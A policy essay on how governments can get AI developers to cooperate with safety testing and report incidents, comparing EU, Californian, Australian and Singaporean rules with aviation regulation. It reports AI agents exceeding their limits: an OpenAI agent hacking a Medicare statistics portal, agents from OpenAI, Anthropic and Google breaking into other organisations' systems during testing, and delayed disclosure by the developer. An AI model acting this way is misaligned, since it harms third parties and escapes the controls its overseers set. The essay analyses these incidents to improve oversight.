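Companies cooperate most readily with government testers when doing so barely disrupts their business, so voluntary cooperation tends to weaken when a test finds something serious. OpenAI was able to fix ChatGPT Agent in one business day and keep selling it, but a fault that took two months to fix could make a company miss an important launch.

### What cooperation costs a company

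Let B be what a company gains from cooperating with a test, such as free expertise and a better reputation, and let C be what cooperation costs it. A company that weighs only these two will cooperate if

B ≥ C.

In an invented example, B is $10 million. A routine test costs $4 million in staff time, so the company agrees to it. Another test would delay a launch and cost $60 million in lost sales, so the company refuses.

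A law can add a penalty, P, for failing to cooperate. If q is the probability that inspectors discover the failure and make the company pay, the condition becomes

B + qP ≥ C.

With q = 0.5 and P = 120, the expected penalty is 60 and the left side is 70, so the company now accepts even the costly test. If a budget cut lowers q to 0.4, the left side drops to 58 and the company refuses again. Officials would notice an open refusal, so q matters most when a company seems to cooperate but, for example, leaves out a bad result.

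The model leaves out a lot. Some managers cooperate because they think it is right, and few know in advance what a test will cost. B may also shrink once there is a penalty, because engineers who used to discuss faults freely may let the company's lawyers answer instead. The model assumes that the government wants the test, but a government that is also promoting the product may prefer a low q. The model also doesn't show whether the test is worthwhile. If the delayed product would have helped hospitals, patients bear some of the harm from the delay.

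### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite advised regulators to start with persuasion and escalate only if a company does not cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base because regulators use it most, followed by warnings, fines, criminal penalties and, at the top, loss of the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

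Punishing every fault would be expensive and would antagonise companies willing to fix their mistakes, but with persuasion alone, unwilling companies could leave theirs unfixed. A regulator with the power to close a company seldom needs to use it, because the company knows it may be closed if it refuses to fix its mistakes.

Regulators also need sanctions between persuasion and the harshest penalty, because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will either hesitate to use it or do too much damage when it does. The US government had few steps between a voluntary test and the export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable offline for everyone. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had more options, and it inspected BSI Bank three times before closing it. Singapore's AI testers can only use persuasion, the base of the enforcement pyramid.

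Escalating enforcement suits frontier AI in one respect, since a government deals with the same few developers repeatedly. But it is a poor fit for the worst risks. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government can't send a warning letter and wait for a second offence, so it needs to start with stronger measures.

Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that friendly, repeated dealings between a regulator and a company can lead to capture. They proposed bringing in a public interest group as a third party, with three rights: to see all the information the regulator sees, to take part when the other two negotiate, and to sue or prosecute if the regulator fails to. In Singapore's sandbox, for example, a trade union with access to the regulator's information could have seen whether a hiring tool favoured men. Companies can also win over such a group, or the group can make unreasonable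 demands, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the role.

### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident in Australia shows what happens when a company decides for itself when to report. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and texts that the government tabled in Parliament.

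OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

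OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that there was no evidence it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of Parliament and described new internal measures to control agents.

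No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report the breach. The Cyber Security Act (2024) requires businesses to report ransomware payments, but sharing information about other significant incidents is voluntary. Privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data they hold, and critical infrastructure rules require operators to report attacks. These duties fall on the victim of a hack, so they don't cover a company whose software carried it out.

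California, where OpenAI is based, already required incident reports under its frontier AI law, SB 53. But the law defines critical safety incidents mostly as those involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach probably fell outside this definition. Even if it had qualified, the report would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to the Australian government.

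A notification deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to send the email. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut almost four weeks from the second period but would not have shortened the first. To do that, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they work. A duty on OpenAI also would not have made Services Australia pass the message on faster.

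OpenAI reported a breach that the Australian government had apparently not noticed, and a badly designed penalty could discourage the next company from doing the same. Suppose reporting a breach costs a company 30 in fines and bad publicity. If the company stays silent, it has a one in ten chance of being found out, and it would then pay the same 30 plus an extra penalty, H, for hiding the breach. The expected cost of silence is 0.1 × (30 + H), so reporting costs less only if H is more than 270. If the law protects companies that report promptly, and this cuts the cost of reporting to 5, H only needs to be more than 20.

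### What Australia proposed

In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) intended existing laws to remain the foundation of its approach to AI, but by November it was planning new ones. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), ministers announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The Australian AI Safety Institute would do the checks. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

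The plans came with a review of the incident by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but the company's conduct afterwards constructive. The review called cooperation with industry central to managing AI, and suggested that officials and staff of frontier developers spend time in each other's organisations. But it called for requirements for prompt and detailed information to underpin that cooperation. This combination is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

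Some of the review's 18 recommendations are tentative. It recommended that the government "consider" compulsory reporting with time limits and explore ways to protect companies that report incidents and near misses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and Reuters, the review also suggested exploring a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

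The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He has a point about fixed fines, since in the model a P of 120 works against a C of 60 but not against a C of 600. Fines that grow with a company's sales partly solve this, as does the threat of losing a market. Criminal liability would put pressure on executives that shareholders can't pay to remove, but it might also make executives reluctant to report anything that could incriminate them.

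### The EU's powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and to report serious incidents without undue delay.

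The Commission has started with the least coercive enforcement steps. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations, both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Companies can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers to these requests. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the answers and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

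The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during testing. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research, though the paper interprets this exemption narrowly. Article 2(8) is broader and exempts any research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

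Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute, which is mainly about whether that second exemption still applies after an escape. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it does. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it escaped from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

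Scannell has the better argument about the exemption's wording, but the Commission has the better argument about its purpose. The exemption exists so that developers can experiment before anyone else is exposed to the risk, and that reason no longer applies when an agent breaks into another company. Courts may still be reluctant to approve a large fine based on a reading that the text does not clearly support.

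The Commission may have other routes. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover some models that a company never releases. The Act's preamble excludes a model used purely internally only if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write its commercial software might therefore come under the Act. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and that future incidents may not be.

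The gap matters because these are not isolated cases. In September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission's scientific advisers worry that many incidents go unreported. Legislators could settle the question by stating that the exemption ends when a model under test gets into someone else's system. Australia's government is considering a duty to keep security controls in place at every stage of development, which would avoid the problem.

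### California after a year

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries give California information about internal use, a stage that the EU's exemption may put out of the Commission's reach. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which raises the chance of detecting violations and requires no extra inspectors.

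*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to check it. Legislators can use what they learn to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

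After a year, the law does more to make companies disclose information than to check it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The public will have to wait for evidence of how well the reporting works, because the state's first anonymized summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

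| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Australia's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Rapidly", with no number yet |
| Government testing | Commission can require access | No general power | Checks by the AI Safety Institute |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | Not yet clear |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Not yet set |

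California's maximum fine is small for companies of this size. With a q of 0.5, it adds half a million dollars to the left side of the condition, which would not persuade a developer to delay a launch by a day. Bad publicity and lawsuits may be stronger deterrents, but both depend on someone finding out about the violation.

### Cost, speed and expertise

Opponents of binding rules object to the cost, which is hardest on small companies. Legislators can address this with thresholds. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, and the EU reserves its strictest duties for the most powerful models. Thresholds don't prevent delays, but a law could limit them by letting a company release its model if officials haven't finished their review within, say, 30 days. An understaffed agency might then run out of time and let dangerous models through.

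The second objection is that law moves too slowly for AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. But a law can fix duties and leave the methods to standards that experts revise more often. The duty to report a break-in will still make sense when today's red-teaming methods are out of date. Australia is considering requiring companies to respond to updated standards as the technology changes. This approach helps only if someone keeps the standards current, and companies will want to help write them, which has both advantages and risks.

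The lack of expertise is the hardest objection to answer. When Australia's government announced its new regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralson, asked where the plan accounted for the people who would do the testing. His society represents technology workers, so it would gain from more of these jobs, but the question is a good one because a regulator that can't understand a developer's evidence may approve whatever it receives.

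Some duties need little technical skill to enforce, such as meeting a 72-hour deadline or publishing a safety framework. For more technical questions, the EU's law lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model. The Australian review's idea of exchanging staff with developers would also help officials learn, although an official who hopes for a job at OpenAI may be reluctant to criticise it. A ban on working for the company for a year or two afterwards would reduce that risk but would also make the post less attractive.

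These objections favour voluntary schemes less than they first seem to, because voluntary testers also need money and experts and struggle to keep up. Binding law adds the power to require cooperation.

### The aviation comparison

In September 2026, Josephine Teo compared AI with civil aviation and argued that flying would never have grown as an industry if passengers had not been able to count on its safety, AsiaOne reported. The history of American aviation supports her argument. In the 1920s, aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal regulation because crashes were frightening customers away, and in 1926 Congress required licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft. Binding rules can therefore help adoption, so they should appeal to a government that wants AI to be more widely used.

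Teo also said that safeguards for AI were still taking shape and needed more research and testing, and that Singapore would build them as it adopted AI. This is a fair reason to delay setting technical pass marks, but not to delay incident reporting. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from reports of things that had gone wrong. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

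Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, which is separate from the aviation regulator, investigates aviation accidents. In May 2024, severe turbulence hit a Singapore Airlines flight from London and one passenger died. The bureau published its first findings eight days later. If an AI agent caused a serious accident in a Singapore hospital, no comparable body would have the job of investigating it and telling the public what went wrong.

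But strict aviation law did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it, but the law allowed the agency to delegate much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. This made sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA could not have hired enough people to replace them.

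The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know the full extent of the change. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep those requirements light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

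A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had concealed important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. The FAA did not use its own powers well either. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

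A compulsory test can fail in the same way as a voluntary one if the company does the checking and controls what the regulator learns. This could happen with AI if a law required safety tests but left developers to run them and summarise the results. SB 53 comes fairly close to this, so its provisions for checking are very important.

But the law made a large difference after the crashes. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf.

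Singapore also had the power to act without waiting for Boeing or the Americans. It barred the MAX from flying in and out of the country on 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash and a day before the United States grounded the aircraft. Singapore has fewer experts on aircraft design than the FAA, but it didn't need to understand MCAS in detail to see that two similar crashes in five months justified a suspension. Its AI testers have no comparable power over a foreign model. A narrow law could provide that power by letting the government suspend a model in hospitals or banks after a serious incident, and it would cost companies nothing until an incident occurred.

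### Terms that a partnership can adopt

Governments can improve some terms without new legislation, most easily by publishing the agreements. Britain has published the text of its memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Verify Foundation publishes its membership charter. The US government has not published its testing agreements. A useful agreement would state which models the company shares and when, how long testers have, who decides on fixes and who can remove material from a report. Technical secrets could go in a confidential annex.

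The company and its tester could also agree to share results with a regulator. Singapore's sandbox allows this but doesn't require it. The country's banking law is a stricter precedent. A bank chooses and pays its auditor, but the auditor must immediately tell the Monetary Authority about serious breaches of the law. AI testers could have a similar duty to report faults that endanger the public, while ordinary faults stayed between the tester and the client. Companies would be more willing to accept this if the regulator promised not to punish a fault that they reported and fixed promptly.

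Some laws and voluntary codes already set deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days in most cases, and the EU's voluntary code gives signatories two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Singapore requires organisations to report a serious data breach within three days of establishing that it is serious. Its memorandum with Anthropic could set a deadline for AI incidents, in place of the company's assurance that it will share information as quickly as it responsibly can. The Medicare case suggests also naming a contact on each side who answers at any hour.

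The parties also need to agree on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach even though it hurt nobody. A very broad definition would give officials too many trivial reports to handle, so the parties could set a short deadline for reporting break-ins to other people's systems and ask for a monthly summary of lesser failures.

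Seats for affected groups are less common in AI testing, but governments have tried them in other fields. The EU pays organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment to take part in writing European standards. Without that money, a consumer group may have nobody to send to meetings that companies can always staff with paid engineers. In Singapore, unions, employers and the government have negotiated wage guidelines together since 1972, and they also worked out the proposals behind the Workplace Fairness Act.

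IMDA could use that model for tests of hiring tools, with a union helping to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. Singapore's main union federation has close ties to the ruling party, so it may be reluctant to oppose a policy that ministers favour. Adding a consumer group or an organisation for migrant workers would make the arrangement more independent.

Finally, everyone involved can declare their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic already have conflict-of-interest rules for their outside evaluators. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list their affiliations at the end of their summary, so readers can see that one contributor has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, but it helps readers see where to be more careful. Governments also have interests to declare. If the Singapore AI Safety Institute published a test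 of Claude, it could disclose in one sentence that the state owns shares in Anthropic and uses the company's products.

A company can still refuse any of these terms in a voluntary agreement, but a government that buys AI can put them in the contract, which a court can enforce. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, similarly recommends that organisations use strong contractual protections until legislation catches up. GovTech could require Anthropic to report any incident involving Claude within three days as a condition of using it for public services. That would protect the government as a customer, but it would not help an organisation like Services Australia, which had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agent entered its portal.
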